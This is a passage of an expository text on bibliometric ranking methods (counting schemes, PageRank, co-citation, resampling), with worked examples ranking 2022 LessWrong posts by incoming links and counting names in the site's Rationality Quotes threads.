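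The same rules apply to counting papers, and *Full and Fractional Counting in Bibliometric Networks* (2016) gives an example. Researchers 1, 2 and 3 write one paper together, researchers 1 and 3 write another, and researchers 2 and 4 write a third. Full counting gives the first three researchers two papers each and researcher 4 one paper, for a total of seven, although there are only three papers. Fractional counting gives the first three 0.83 each and researcher 4 0.5, which adds up to three.

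Most citation studies use full counting, according to *Field-normalized citation impact indicators and the choice of an appropriate counting method* (2015). A common objection to fractional counting, which divides credit among co-authors, is that they rarely contribute equally, but full counting also treats them equally. Fractional counting may also seem unfair to people who collaborate, because a joint paper adds less to their total than a paper they wrote alone. Its defenders reply that full counting gives collaboration an unfair advantage. *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015) mentions the view that full counting measures participation and fractional counting measures something closer to contribution.

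The choice of counting method can matter a great deal in AI safety, where someone who writes posts alone may be compared with someone at a company whose papers have dozens of authors. Under full counting, a paper with 40 authors and 200 citations adds 200 citations to each author's total, or 8,000 in all, while a post by one person with 200 links adds 200. A sign of this problem is a block of co-authors ranked together with almost identical scores, all from one famous paper.

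Full counting has an even larger effect on links between authors or institutions, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of co-authors. In a network of universities linked by joint publications, *Constructing bibliometric networks* (2016) found that 0.05 percent of the publications produced 62 percent of the links under full counting, but only 4.0 percent under fractional counting. Fractional counting is the better default for ranking individual influence, and publishing both counts shows readers which authors' ranks depend on the method.

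### Four measures and a five-work example

There are several ways to score the finished graph. Let aᵢⱼ be 1 if work i cites work j, and 0 otherwise. The in-degree of work i, its plain citation count, is

kᵢ = Σⱼ aⱼᵢ.

PageRank, which Google's founders devised for ranking web pages, also takes into account which works the citations come from. Imagine a reader who begins at a random work. With probability d, usually 0.85, the reader follows one of its references, chosen at random. Otherwise, or if the work cites nothing, the reader jumps to any work in the graph. The PageRank of a work is the share of the time that the reader spends there in the long run:

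Pᵢ = (1 − d)/N + d × (Σⱼ aⱼᵢPⱼ/rⱼ + Z/N).

Here N is the number of works, rⱼ is the number of works in the graph that j cites, Z is the combined score of all works that cite nothing, and d is the damping factor. The sum covers only works that cite something.

The two remaining measures describe pairs of works. Co-citation is the number of later works that cite both i and j:

cᵢⱼ = Σₖ aₖᵢaₖⱼ.

Bibliographic coupling is the number of references that i and j have in common:

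bᵢⱼ = Σₖ aᵢₖaⱼₖ.

*Mapping the Intellectual Structure of Social Network Research* (Cui and Dong, 2025) traces co-citation to a 1973 article by Small and coupling to a 1963 article by Kessler. Some authors use the terms loosely. For instance, Clement and colleagues call their ordinary citation graph a "co-citation network".

An example with five works, A to E, shows how the measures differ. B cites A, C cites B, D cites both B and C, and E cites C.

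| Work | Cites | In-degree | PageRank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | nothing | 1 | 0.336 |
| B | A | 2 | 0.292 |
| C | B | 2 | 0.198 |
| D | B and C | 0 | 0.087 |
| E | C | 0 | 0.087 |

The PageRank scores can be found by hand. Every work receives the same basic amount s from the reader's random jumps. Nobody cites D or E, so each has a score of s. D divides its score between two references and E gives its score to one, so

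C = s + 0.85 × (s/2 + s) = 2.275s.

B receives the other half of D's contribution and all of C's:

B = s + 0.85 × (s/2 + 2.275s) = 3.359s.

A's only citation comes from B:

A = s + 0.85 × 3.359s = 3.855s.

The five scores must add up to 1, so 11.489s = 1 and s = 0.087. Substituting this value for s gives the figures in the table. Because A is the only work that cites nothing, we can check that s equals 0.15/5 + 0.85 × 0.336/5, which is also 0.087.

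The same graph has one co-cited pair, B and C, because D cites both. The only coupled pairs are C and D, which both cite B, and D and E, which both cite C. A has the highest PageRank but belongs to no pair.

Co-citation and coupling show which works are related, but they don't rank authors. The co-citation count for two papers can rise for decades as new works cite them both, while their coupling is fixed once both are published. Long reference lists can distort co-citation, because a survey with 100 references creates 4,950 co-cited pairs. If many pairs have a count of one, the analyst should check whether they all come from the same survey.

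### Why A comes first

A ranks first with only one citation because that citation comes from B, which has a high score and cites nothing else in the graph. B contributes 0.85 × 0.292, or 0.248, about three quarters of A's score. C and D indirectly raise A's score by citing B.

This is correct if B really builds on A. Suppose A is an obscure paper that first made an argument, and B is a popular book that explained it. Later authors read the book and cite only that. The plain count gives the paper one citation, while PageRank also gives it some credit for the citations to the book. The 2009 paper on PageRank's promise and pitfalls presents this as the method's main attraction, because the analyst can account for the importance of the citing works without reading them.

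Paper A gets the same score whether paper B builds on it or cites it only for a definition. Suppose also that B has 50 references and only A is in the corpus. A reader who picks references at random would go from B to A one time in fifty if the graph were complete, but does so every time in the graph as built. A narrow corpus can therefore greatly inflate the scores of the few works it includes.

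Age produces a similar error. Papers cite earlier papers, so a reader who keeps following references moves back in time and ends up among the oldest works in the graph. *MAIR* (2021) reports that PageRank favoured earlier papers in a citation graph of 525 papers on explainable AI. *Ranking in evolving complex networks* (2017) describes simulations in which every node had a known quality. PageRank recovered that quality less well than a plain count of incoming links when nodes stopped making links long before they stopped attracting them. Papers fit this condition because their references are fixed at publication, but new citations can arrive for decades.

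The data in *Biblioranking fundamental physics* show why merit and age are hard to separate. Steven Weinberg's "A Model of Leptons", dated 1968 in the data, had 11,157 citations, and a 1998 paper by Juan Maldacena had 13,242, but Weinberg's paper scored more than seven times higher on a measure based on PageRank. It is one of the foundations of modern particle physics, so it deserves a high score, but researchers also had thirty more years to build on it.

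A straightforward correction is to score every work at the same age. Li and Jacobson computed each paper's PageRank on the graph as it stood a fixed number of years after publication. They also multiplied the score by the number of papers, N, because the average score is 1/N, which falls as the graph grows. In the five-work example, this gives A a score of 1.68, meaning the random reader visits A 1.68 times as often as an average work.

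*Identification of milestone papers through time-balanced network centrality* (2016) tested CiteRank, a variant in which the reader's random jumps favour recent works, and found that it didn't remove the bias. It proposed comparing each work with others published at around the same time:

Rᵢ = (Pᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ,

where μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of the PageRank scores of those works. A work with a score of 2 is two standard deviations above its contemporaries, and one with a negative score is below their average. This is probably the best choice for recent AI safety papers. It works less well for the early 2000s, when the field produced so few papers that the mean and standard deviation would depend on a handful of them.

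### Do rankings survive if only important citations count?

Many references contribute little to the work that cites them, so a ranking might change if only the important ones counted. Jeong and colleagues tested this in five fields, including quantum computing and natural language processing. They had a version of the language model DeepSeek-R1 read each paper and pick its most important references. References appeared only as numbers so that the model could not choose famous names. One prompt asked for references that provided essential background, and the other asked for those that inspired the paper. The resulting graphs kept about 16 to 27 percent of the citations.

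The team then calculated PageRank for authors. The Pearson correlation between scores from the full graph and scores from the thinned ones ranged from 0.74 to 0.97, where 1 would be perfect agreement, but it depends heavily on the few authors with very high scores. The Spearman correlation, which compares ranks, was between 0.72 and 0.76. The Spearman values for quantum computing and gravitational waves are identical to four decimal places, so one set may be a copying error.

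Jeong and colleagues conclude that the rankings are very consistent, which is fair for the top of the list. They also ranked network scientists by plain citation count, and each thinned graph kept nine of the full graph's top ten, with Mark Newman first every time. But a rank correlation of about 0.75 allows large changes further down, where many authors have only a few citations and losing one or two can move them a long way.

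The agreement is also less informative than it looks. The two prompts often selected different references from the same paper. Where at least one prompt picked several, only about 30 percent of the references chosen by either prompt were chosen by both. The team also thinned the graphs by picking references at random, and papers' citation counts in these random graphs had a Pearson correlation of 0.89 to 0.96 with their counts in the model's graphs. Heavily cited papers apparently stay near the top however the analyst thins the graph, provided the losses are spread fairly evenly. In AI safety the losses fall mostly on forum posts, and this study gives no reason to think that a ranking would stay stable under such uneven losses.

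### Removing a citing author and resampling the works

An analyst can use the existing data to test whether a ranking depends on a few citing works. One way is to delete every arrow that starts from a prolific citing author's works and recalculate the scores. The works themselves stay in the graph so that others' citations of them still count. Repeating this for each of the ten most prolific authors shows whether anyone's rank depends on one person's citations. The check is especially useful for forums, where a few people write a large share of the posts.

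If each work in the five-work example has a different author, removing D's citations leaves A, B and C with one citation each, so B and C lose their lead in the plain count. The PageRank order doesn't change, with A at 0.332, B at 0.268 and C at 0.193. If the only citation that C makes is removed instead, C leads with 0.288, ahead of A with 0.280 and B with 0.180. A loses first place even though the removed citation was not to A. PageRank can therefore depend on citations several steps away, which don't appear in an author's own citation list.

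The other check is to resample the citing works, a method called the bootstrap. If the corpus has 3,000 citing works, the analyst draws 3,000 at random, putting each one back before drawing the next, so that some appear several times and about 37 percent not at all. The analyst then recalculates the ranking and repeats the process, typically 1,000 times. If an author ranks between 4th and 19th in 95 percent of the samples, reporting only that they ranked 7th would be misleading.

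Nakajima and colleagues used 1,000 such draws to study how sharply a research area's literature divides into groups. They also compared the draws that included a given citing paper with those that left it out, to identify the papers most closely tied to their result. The same comparison could show which citing works keep an author near the top of a ranking.

The five-work example has four citing works, so there are only 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 possible draws, few enough to count without sampling. B has twice as many citations as A but is ahead in only 160 of the draws, or 62.5 percent. The two are tied in 49, and A is ahead in 47. Differences of one or two citations mean equally little in a real ranking, and many authors outside the top few differ by no more than that.

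Resampling can't correct for works missing from the corpus. It also understates the uncertainty if the citing works are not independent. For example, drawing individual texts from the alignment foundations cluster of the 2022 map would treat Stuart Armstrong's citation habits as 154 separate opinions. In such a corpus, it is better to draw authors at random and include all their texts.

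## Worked example: links between LessWrong posts

In December 2023 Raemon, a member of LessWrong's team, queried the site's database to find which posts from 2022 had the most incoming links. LessWrong was holding its annual review, in which users vote on the best posts of an earlier year, and Raemon hoped that ranking posts by links would turn up good ones that voters had overlooked. The first 99 posts in the resulting spreadsheet each have at least 11 links, and the list is short enough for a reader to check the sums by hand.

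The spreadsheet is a snapshot from late 2023. A user later asked which LessWrong posts other posts cite most, and was told that the site had no live count, only this spreadsheet. Nobody seems to have published a newer count, although an analyst could try to make one from the downloadable collections of LessWrong posts and comments.

The closest later work is Matt Brooks's ranking of EA Forum authors. He applied PageRank to posts and comments from 2024 and 2025, drawing an arrow from each commenter to the post's author. Toby Tremlett came first by a wide margin. He is a content strategist at the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the forum, and his job is to make it a good place for discussion. Brooks describes the score as a measure of how much attention authors attract in the comments. Attracting comments is different from having other writers refer to one's work, so the ranking does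 not update LessWrong's.

### The columns and the top posts

The spreadsheet gives each post's karma, its number of pingbacks, and its number of pingbacks from people other than its author. Two more columns use the karma of the linking texts. As in the formula for in-degree, kᵢ is the number of links to post i, and aⱼᵢ is 1 if text j links to it and 0 otherwise. If vⱼ is the karma of text j, then

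total pingback karma: Tᵢ = Σⱼ aⱼᵢvⱼ

average pingback karma: Tᵢ / kᵢ.

The table shows the six posts with the most links, followed by two posts that tie for 21st place with 28 links each.

| Post | Author | Karma | Links | From others | Total pingback karma | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI Ruin | Eliezer Yudkowsky | 870 | 159 | 157 | 12,518 | 79 |
| Simulators | janus | 612 | 128 | 123 | 7,723 | 60 |
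| A central AI alignment problem | Nate Soares | 273 | 97 | 90 | 7,728 | 80 |
| Without specific countermeasures... | Ajeya Cotra | 367 | 84 | 84 | 5,147 | 61 |
| MIRI announces new "Death With Dignity" strategy | Eliezer Yudkowsky | 334 | 74 | 73 | 8,158 | 110 |
| Reward is not the optimization target | Alex Turner | 341 | 63 | 46 | 4,517 | 72 |
| Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer | Paul Christiano | 862 | 28 | 28 | 1,860 | 66 |
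| Notes on Resolve | David Gross | 9 | 28 | 0 | 514 | 18 |

"AGI Ruin" is Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. "Simulators" argues that a language model is better understood as a simulator of many characters than as an agent with its own goals. In his post, Soares warns of a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to new areas but its good behaviour does not.

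Self-links hardly matter at the very top. The first six posts stay in the same order without them.

The list covers LessWrong posts on all subjects, but judging by their titles, 27 of the 29 most-linked posts are about AI, so the link count is close to a count for AI safety. A commenter counted 18 AI posts among the 29 posts from 2022 with the most karma, adjusted for inflation. Links may favour AI because people who write about it build on one another's posts, while readers can vote for an essay about sleep or medicine without ever writing about the subject.

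### From posts to authors

The 99 posts have 2,479 links between them, of which 1,976 come from people other than the author. Adding up the links for each author's posts gives the following top twelve authors.

| Author | Posts | Links | From others | Total pingback karma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steven Byrnes | 13 | 259 | 64 | 17,306 |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 3 | 254 | 251 | 22,307 |
| John Wentworth | 9 | 224 | 203 | 14,228 |
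| Nate Soares | 6 | 196 | 163 | 16,894 |
| janus | 2 | 161 | 153 | 10,589 |
| Alex Turner | 5 | 140 | 109 | 10,517 |
| Evan Hubinger | 4 | 112 | 84 | 8,533 |
| Ajeya Cotra | 2 | 103 | 103 | 6,701 |
| Neel Nanda | 3 | 96 | 78 | 6,602 |
| Adam Shimi | 4 | 84 | 65 | 5,460 |
| Paul Christiano | 4 | 81 | 79 | 4,967 |
| David Gross | 3 | 69 | 0 | 1,272 |

Byrnes has the most links to his posts, 259, which is five more than any other author, but 195 of them come from his own posts. Without self-links, he drops to eleventh and Yudkowsky leads by a wide margin. Wentworth loses only 21 links and moves up to second.

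The cutoff affects these totals. Someone who wrote twenty posts with ten links each would not appear, even though 200 links would be enough for fourth place. The spreadsheet also names only one account per post. For example, it credits "Causal Scrubbing" to a single user, although the title attributes the work to Redwood Research, a safety research organisation. Co-authors, if any, receive no credit, so the ranking uses neither full nor fractional counting. This makes little difference for people who mostly write alone, such as Yudkowsky and Byrnes.

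### Chapters that link to each other

Twelve of Byrnes's thirteen posts belong to "Intro to brain-like-AGI safety", a series of 15 chapters. The chapters refer readers to earlier and later chapters, and each reference counts as a link. If every chapter links to all the others, a series of n chapters produces n(n − 1) links even if nobody else links to it. A 15-chapter series would then produce 210 links, while the same text published as five long posts would produce at most 20.

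The twelve chapters on the list have 247 incoming links, 191 of them from Byrnes. Chapter 3, on how the brain combines learned and built-in systems, has the most, with 28 from him and 9 from other people. Only 14 other chapters could have linked to it, so if the count includes each linking text only once, at least 14 of his 28 links must come from his comments or from posts outside the series. The same calculation for every chapter shows that at least 41 of his 191 links come from outside the series. Cross-references within the series explain most of his total, but he also kept using some of the chapters in other writing.

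"Notes on Resolve", part of David Gross's series on virtues, is the most extreme case of self-linking. All 28 links to it come from his own posts, as do all 27 links to "Notes on Rationality" and all 14 to "Notes on Caution". These links are not evidence that Gross's posts helped readers, though the posts may have helped many.

Byrnes and Gross account for more than half of the self-links to the 99 posts (264 of 503). Of the other ten authors in the table, five lose between 17 and 25 percent of their links when self-links are excluded. The other five lose less than 10 percent, and Cotra loses none. An analyst who looked only at the overall share of self-links, 20 percent, could easily miss that they are unevenly spread and can change the ranking.

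### Is follow-up work evidence of value?

When commenters raised the problem of self-links, Raemon agreed to add a column without them but defended keeping them in the total pingback karma. Raemon argued that if an author's follow-up work gets a lot of karma, that is a useful signal about the original post, even if the author links to it freely. This is reasonable, because a researcher who publishes an idea and then three popular posts that depend on it has shown that the idea can support further work, and a count of only other people's links would miss this.

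In Gross's case, the figures support the argument that a series few people vote for can't push its own chapters up the ranking when links are weighted by karma. The texts that link to "Notes on Resolve" have an average karma of only 18, so the weighting moves the post from joint 21st place to 94th out of 99.

It works much less well for Byrnes, who is second by total pingback karma, behind Yudkowsky, but eleventh by links from others. The texts linking to his twelve chapters have an average karma of 67, the same as the chapters themselves, as one would expect if most of those texts were other chapters. A reader who votes for chapter 10 adds to the total of every earlier chapter it links to, even if the reader never opened those chapters.

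Later chapters also only loosely count as "follow-up work", since the author had probably planned many of them before knowing how readers would respond to the first. They therefore provide little evidence of whether the first chapter was fruitful, unlike a post written a year later because the earlier idea proved useful.

Self-links seem to give some indication of which of an author's posts matter most. Across the twelve chapters, the number of links from Byrnes correlates with the number from other people at about 0.6. Chapter 3 has the most links from him and ties with chapter 1 for the most from others, while chapters 8, 9 and 10 are near the bottom on both counts. Twelve chapters are too few to establish much, but an analyst choosing which of Byrnes's posts to read first could reasonably use his own links as a guide. Self-links are less useful for comparing him with Yudkowsky, whose three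 posts on the list are not chapters of a series and who had far fewer opportunities to link between them.

Splitting a text into chapters also divides the links it gets from other people, a problem that excluding self-links doesn't solve. No chapter has more than 9 of these links, but the twelve together have 56. Merged into one work, they could rank as high as sixth by links from others, ahead of "Reward is not the optimization target" with 46. The merged count could be lower than 56, because a text that linked to two chapters would count only once. It is probably best to merge each series and leave out self-links when ranking works, though leaving out self-links corrects most of the distortion in a ranking of authors.

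### Posts that people like and posts that people link to

Karma is another possible measure of a post's importance, and it often ranks posts differently from link counts. Christiano's "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer", a response to "AGI Ruin", has 862 karma, almost the same as the original post, but 28 links compared with 159 for "AGI Ruin". Six of the ten posts with the most karma on the list have fewer than 30 links. "What an actually pessimistic containment strategy looks like" has 647 karma and 17 links. Hubinger's "How likely is deceptive alignment?" has only 101 karma but 48 links, 35 of them from other people.

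One likely reason is that people vote and link for different purposes. A reader can vote for Christiano's response because it expresses their view well, and have no reason to mention it later. A writer who needs to explain what "sharp left turn" means will link to Soares's post. Posts that introduce a term or give the standard statement of a position therefore collect links for years, including from people who disagree with them.

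This makes links the better guide to which posts later writers used as reference points, but not clearly the better guide to influence. Christiano's response could have persuaded hundreds of readers that Yudkowsky was too pessimistic. If they went on with their work without writing about it, the effect would show up only in the post's karma, if at all.

The annual review provides a third comparison. *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* reports that LessWrong users published 5,330 posts in 2022, of which 168 reached the final vote. A post needed at least two preliminary votes and one written review to qualify. Of the 333 people who voted, 121 had at least 1,000 karma, and they cast 56 percent of the votes.

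| Post | Rank by links | Rank in the vote |
|---|---|---|
| AGI Ruin | 1 | 1 |
| Simulators | 2 | 15 |
| A central AI alignment problem | 3 | 43 |
| Without specific countermeasures... | 4 | 10 |
| MIRI announces new "Death With Dignity" strategy | 5 | 2 |
| Reward is not the optimization target | 6 | 5 |
| How likely is deceptive alignment? | 8 | not among the 161 with a positive score |
| Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer | 21 (tied) | 3 |

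The vote and the link count agree fairly well on which posts rank near the top. Two posts tie for tenth place by links, which makes a top eleven, and ten of those are among the 50 highest in the vote. The order within that group differs quite a lot between the two measures, and Christiano's third place in the vote is much closer to his rank by karma than to his rank by links.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the rankings were independent. Raemon published the link count to help people choose posts for the review, so some may have voted for a post because they saw it there. A post's absence from the results is also hard to interpret. None of Byrnes's twelve chapters appears in them, but this could be because nobody reviewed the chapters rather than because voters thought poorly of them. The review has continued to rely on votes. According to *Voting results for the 2024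 review*, 196 posts from that year received a review and a positive total, and 50 of them earned a place in the site's "Best of LessWrong" collection.

### What weighting by karma adds

A plain count gives a link from a widely read essay the same weight as one from an unpopular post. Total pingback karma gives the essay's link more weight, which makes sense if more people saw it. Ranking by total pingback karma instead of the plain count moves "Death With Dignity" from fifth place to second, because the texts that link to it have an average karma of 110, and "Simulators" drops from second to fourth.

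The effect can be larger further down the list. "Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations" has 20 links with an average karma of 118, for a total of 2,360. "A transparency and interpretability tech tree" has almost the same total, 2,367, from 32 links. Shimi's "How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment" has 28 links, as many as Christiano's response, but less than half the total pingback karma of that response.

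Like PageRank, this method gives some links more weight than others, but it bases the weight on votes instead of further links. One commenter suggested computing PageRank for LessWrong posts. That would remove the dependence on votes, but PageRank's random reader could spend a long time following links between the chapters of a series, so the analyst would still need to remove self-links first.

Votes do not all count equally. On the scale that jimrandomh and others describe in LessWrong's guide to voting, an ordinary vote is worth one point, or two if the voter has at least 1,000 karma. A strong vote is worth one point from a new user, six from a user with 1,000 karma, ten from one with 25,000, and sixteen from one with 500,000. Five strong votes from users with 25,000 karma therefore add as many points as fifty votes from new users.

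Weighting links by karma therefore builds the preferences of established users into the measure. These users earned their karma by writing things that earlier users liked, and a link gains weight when it appears in a post that they like. An author who influenced newcomers or an unpopular minority on the site would rank lower by total pingback karma than by a plain count of links.

A LessWrong developer has defended weighted votes by arguing that new users who arrive when something becomes popular dominate the voting on most other sites. Vote weight also rises slowly with karma, since a user needs 500 times as much karma for a strong vote worth sixteen points as for one worth six. *Revisiting the karma system*, a critique of a similar system on the EA Forum, finds this less reassuring. Its author had published fewer than a dozen full posts there and already had a vote worth five points, close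 to six.

The critique also argues that karma inflates as users gain voting power, so recent posts receive higher scores than equally good older ones. If the same happened on LessWrong, a link from a 2023 post would count for more than a link from an equally popular post from early 2022. An analyst could correct for this by dividing each linking text's karma by the average for the month it was posted.

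### Earlier work, silent readers and late posts

The list includes only posts from 2022, so it leaves out the texts that first brought many people to the subject, such as Yudkowsky's early LessWrong posts and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. A 2023 writer who had learned most of what they knew from these sources might link only to "AGI Ruin" as a convenient recent summary. The link would then count toward "AGI Ruin", even though the influence came mostly from the older work. An all-time list would include the early posts, but they would have had over a decade longer to collect links than the 2022 posts.

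The count also includes only links from LessWrong itself. The site's database doesn't record references to a post in arXiv papers, newsletters or AI companies' internal documents. The count also misses most readers. Someone who reads "Simulators", changes their research plans and never posts on LessWrong adds nothing to its 128 links. Karma reflects somewhat more readers, because voting takes less effort than writing, but voting still requires an account.

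The spreadsheet also doesn't show who made the links. The 157 links to "AGI Ruin" from other people could come from 150 writers or from 40 who link to it repeatedly. The first would suggest much wider influence, but an analyst would need the linking texts to tell which is true.

Finally, posts from different months had different amounts of time to collect links. By December 2023, a post from January 2022 had been online for about 23 months, and one from late December 2022 for less than 12. If each received one link a month, the older post would have 23 links and rank 34th, while the newer one would have 11 and barely make the list. A fairer count would include only the links each post received in its first eleven months, since every 2022 post had been online at least that long when Raemon ran the query. This requires the date of each link, which the spreadsheet doesn't give.

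## Worked example: quotation counts on LessWrong

LessWrong users have also counted quotations. Most pingbacks record one LessWrong writer linking to another, but a quotation can come from any book, film or speech, so a list of the most quoted people might show which outside thinkers the site's users drew on. The lists described here cover rationality in general, not AI safety, but a count of names in AI safety texts could go wrong in the same ways.

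*Rationality Quotes*, a short history on LessWrong, traces the site's custom of sharing quotations to Yudkowsky, who posted from his collection of quotations on Overcoming Bias when he had no ordinary post ready. From April 2009, LessWrong had a monthly thread in which users posted quotations as comments and voted on them. The threads shrank as the site declined, and the last regular one covered April to June 2017. The user DanielVarga wrote a script that gathered the best quotations into yearly collections.

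### How the script counted

For the first collection, *Best of Rationality Quotes 2009/2010*, the script kept comments with at least 4 karma and ignored replies, which were often remarks about a quotation. This gave 774 entries, compared with 1,358 when replies were included. Later editions raised the threshold to 10 karma.

A reader asked which people LessWrong quoted most. Varga answered that a proper count would need software that recognises names and merges the different forms of each one. As a quick substitute, Varga used a script to list the most frequent capitalised words in the comments, then removed every word in a spellchecker's dictionary and tidied the rest by hand. The resulting list consists mostly of surnames. Without the dictionary filter, the 2013 list would have started with "I" (1,523 times), "The" (1,327) and "It" (558).

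The figures appear to be running totals from 2009. The table shows some of the leading names.

| Name | 2009/2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graham | missing | missing | missing | 43 |
| Russell | 16 | 26 | 26 | 41 |
| Feynman | 12 | 28 | 28 | 39 |
| Pratchett | 11 | 18 | 18 | 30 |
| Chesterton | 9 | 12 | 12 | 29 |
| Einstein | 10 | 15 | 15 | 27 |
| Nietzsche | 12 | 18 | 18 | 25 |

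In *Best of Rationality Quotes, 2012 Edition*, the physicist Richard Feynman has the highest quotation count, 28, followed by the philosopher Bertrand Russell with 26 and the novelist Terry Pratchett with 18. These counts are almost certainly a year out of date, because all 39 names in the 2011 edition's table have the same counts in 2012, even though the 2012 collection contains 434 new quotations. A second table, which totals the karma of the comments containing each name, did change. For example, the essayist G.K. Chesterton's total rose from 195 to 392.

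The counts also include comments that scored too low for the collections. In the first edition, the German general Rommel has 4 mentions but a karma total of 2, which would be impossible if every comment counted had at least 4 karma. Varga probably searched all of the roughly 1,100 quotations posted by then. If so, the table shows what users chose to post, whether or not readers liked it.

### Names that are not authors

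Varga warned readers in 2011 that the table counted mentions, not authors, and that Marx and Hitler appeared mostly as subjects of the quotations. Hitler has 66 karma in that year's list, the same as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and one point more than the economist John Maynard Keynes.

Keynes appears again as "Maynard", with 81. Adding the two scores would presumably double-count many comments that contain both words. "Maynard" may also include the biologist John Maynard Smith. The film director Hayao Miyazaki also appears twice, with 60 karma under each name. Identical scores for a first name and a surname are a good sign that the same comments produced both.

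The opposite error is counting several people as one. "Scott" had 8 mentions in the first edition. When it reappeared in 2011, a reader pointed out that it probably combined the cartoonist Scott Adams, Scott Aaronson and the novelist R. Scott Bakker, and Varga removed it from that year's list. "Wilson", "Johnson" and "Clark" stayed in, though each is a common surname. In a corpus of AI safety texts, "Russell" could mean Bertrand or Stuart. Some entries may not refer to a real person's words. "Meier", with 9 mentions in 2011, probably comes from aphorisms by invented characters in the video game *Sid Meier's Alpha Centauri*, which has its designer's name in the title.

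Missing names are harder to notice than wrong ones. The programmer and essayist Paul Graham should have led the 2013 list with 43 mentions, but his surname was in the spellchecker's dictionary, so the filter removed it. He also had 800 karma, compared with Russell's 564. After a reader's question, Varga checked and found that Bacon, Newton, Franklin, Shaw, Silver and Pinker were missing too. Varga added them for 2013 but did not correct the earlier editions, where Graham may also have ranked high. The first edition lists "Ayn" but not "Rand", presumably because "rand" is in the dictionary as a currency.

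A quotation can be counted for the wrong person even when the name is identified correctly. In *Rationality Quotes: December 2010*, a user posted a quotation under Chesterton's name and then noted that people usually attribute it to the writer Andrew Lang, but in a word count the quotation still counts toward Chesterton's total.

The analyst can avoid most of these mistakes by separating the attribution from the quoted text and matching full names in the attribution against a list of people and their aliases, much as one merges author names in citation data. Someone should still read about a hundred of the matches. That would have revealed the Hitler error at once, but finding Graham requires searching the original text for names that ought to be there.

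### The ban on quoting LessWrong

Even a perfect name count would have missed most of what LessWrong users quoted from one another, because the regular quotation threads had a rule against quoting the site's own posts and comments. *LW/OB Rationality Quotes—August 2009* repeats that rule, which also covered Overcoming Bias, and provides a separate thread for the excluded quotes. One participant called the thread "insanely incestuous". Of its 14 attributions, ten are to Yudkowsky and two are to Hanson.

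The rule changed several times:

- *Rationality quotes: April 2010* barred both sites, as did the December thread of that year, which added that quoting them was "like shooting fish in a barrel".
- *Rationality Quotes: February 2011* barred only LessWrong, on the grounds that Overcoming Bias was entertaining but "no rationality blog".
- *Rationality Quotes: June 2011* barred both sites again.
- *Rationality Quotes December 2012* still barred both sites, but did not exclude any author by name.
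- *Rationality Quotes October 2013* barred LessWrong, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, and anything by Yudkowsky or Hanson.

Yudkowsky could therefore appear in the earlier threads, but only through what he had written elsewhere. He has 4 mentions in the first edition, and when someone asked where they came from, they were told Hacker News, a technology site, and his Harry Potter story. By the 2013 list, he and Hanson each had 7. The one August 2009 thread that allowed quotations from the two sites has more attributions to Yudkowsky than four and a half years of ordinary threads have mentions of him. The low counts in the ordinary threads mainly reflect the rule. An analyst who downloaded only the comments, without the instructions above them, could easily conclude that the site's users rarely quoted its founder.

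The rules barred quotes from Bostrom's posts on Overcoming Bias, but not from his papers or books. He still appears in none of the tables, the last of which includes everyone with at least 7 mentions. LessWrong users evidently didn't quote him much in these threads, at least before *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. But many of them knew his arguments, and the scarcity of memorable sentences in academic papers could explain the result just as well as a lack of influence.

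### The absence of women

One reader of the 2013 list remarked that they recognised no women's names on it. Others asked what the remark implied and suggested that women might write fewer or worse quotations of this kind, that LessWrong users might post fewer quotations from women, or that voters might give those quotations less karma. Another possibility was that men quote more than women do.

The list shows only that none of the 81 names with at least 7 mentions obviously belongs to a woman. Users did quote some women. Readers pointed to quotations from the animal trainer Karen Pryor and the columnist Megan McArdle, who has 60 karma in the 2011 list, and the "Ayn" of the first edition is presumably Ayn Rand. The cutoff also hides anyone quoted only once or twice, so the table would look the same even if the threads contained fifty women with two quotations each.

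Choosing between the explanations would require recording the sex of the author and the poster of every quotation, along with its score. The voting explanation would be the easiest to test, because it predicts that women's quotations scored lower than men's in the same month. Testing the others would also require a baseline, such as the share of women among the authors whom users read. *Women who speak about Artificial Intelligence in the Spanish digital press (2017-2021)* (2026) found that women made up 23.59 percent of 4,132 sources in news coverage, but this is a poor baseline for LessWrong's list because so many of the people on it lived when few women could publish.

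### A more careful count of philosophers

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an online reference work by academic philosophers, provides a useful comparison. A philosophy blogger searched it for well-known names and counted the articles containing each, for the Leiter Reports post *Which philosophers are mentioned in the most articles at the Stanford Encyclopedia*. Plato came first with 1,012 articles, ahead of Aristotle with 1,001 and Kant with 801. Each article counts only once, so a long entry about Kant adds no more to his total than an article that mentions him in passing.

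This method avoids the spellchecker's errors, but it produces false matches. The blogger left out George Berkeley, David Lewis, William James and Bacon because their names brought up too many irrelevant results ("Berkeley", for instance, is also a university), but thought that Berkeley and Lewis would surely have made the top 30. John Stuart Mill and Russell stayed in after some checking. Naming the omissions is better than dropping them silently, as the LessWrong filter did with Graham. This search can only find people the blogger thought of, while a count that starts from the text can turn up unexpected names. The main ranking also excludes living philosophers, some of whom would have made the top 30.

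The encyclopedia's ranking matched earlier polls on the blog fairly well, except that it placed twentieth-century analytic philosophers higher. LessWrong's ranking of the same people looks very different.

| Philosopher | Encyclopedia articles | LessWrong mentions, to 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Plato | 1,012 | 11 |
| Aristotle | 1,001 | 13 |
| Kant | 801 | fewer than 7 |
| Hume | 590 | 12 |
| Frege | 395 | fewer than 7 |
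| Wittgenstein | 371 | 13 |
| Russell | 303 | 41 |
| Nietzsche | 181 | 25 |

More than four times as many encyclopedia articles mention Kant as mention Nietzsche, but the LessWrong threads mention Nietzsche at least four times as often as Kant. Part of the difference must come from the different interests of forum users and professional philosophers. Style probably matters too. Nietzsche wrote aphorisms and Russell wrote popular essays, while Kant's and Gottlob Frege's arguments run over many pages and rarely fit into a comment.

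### What people quote, and why

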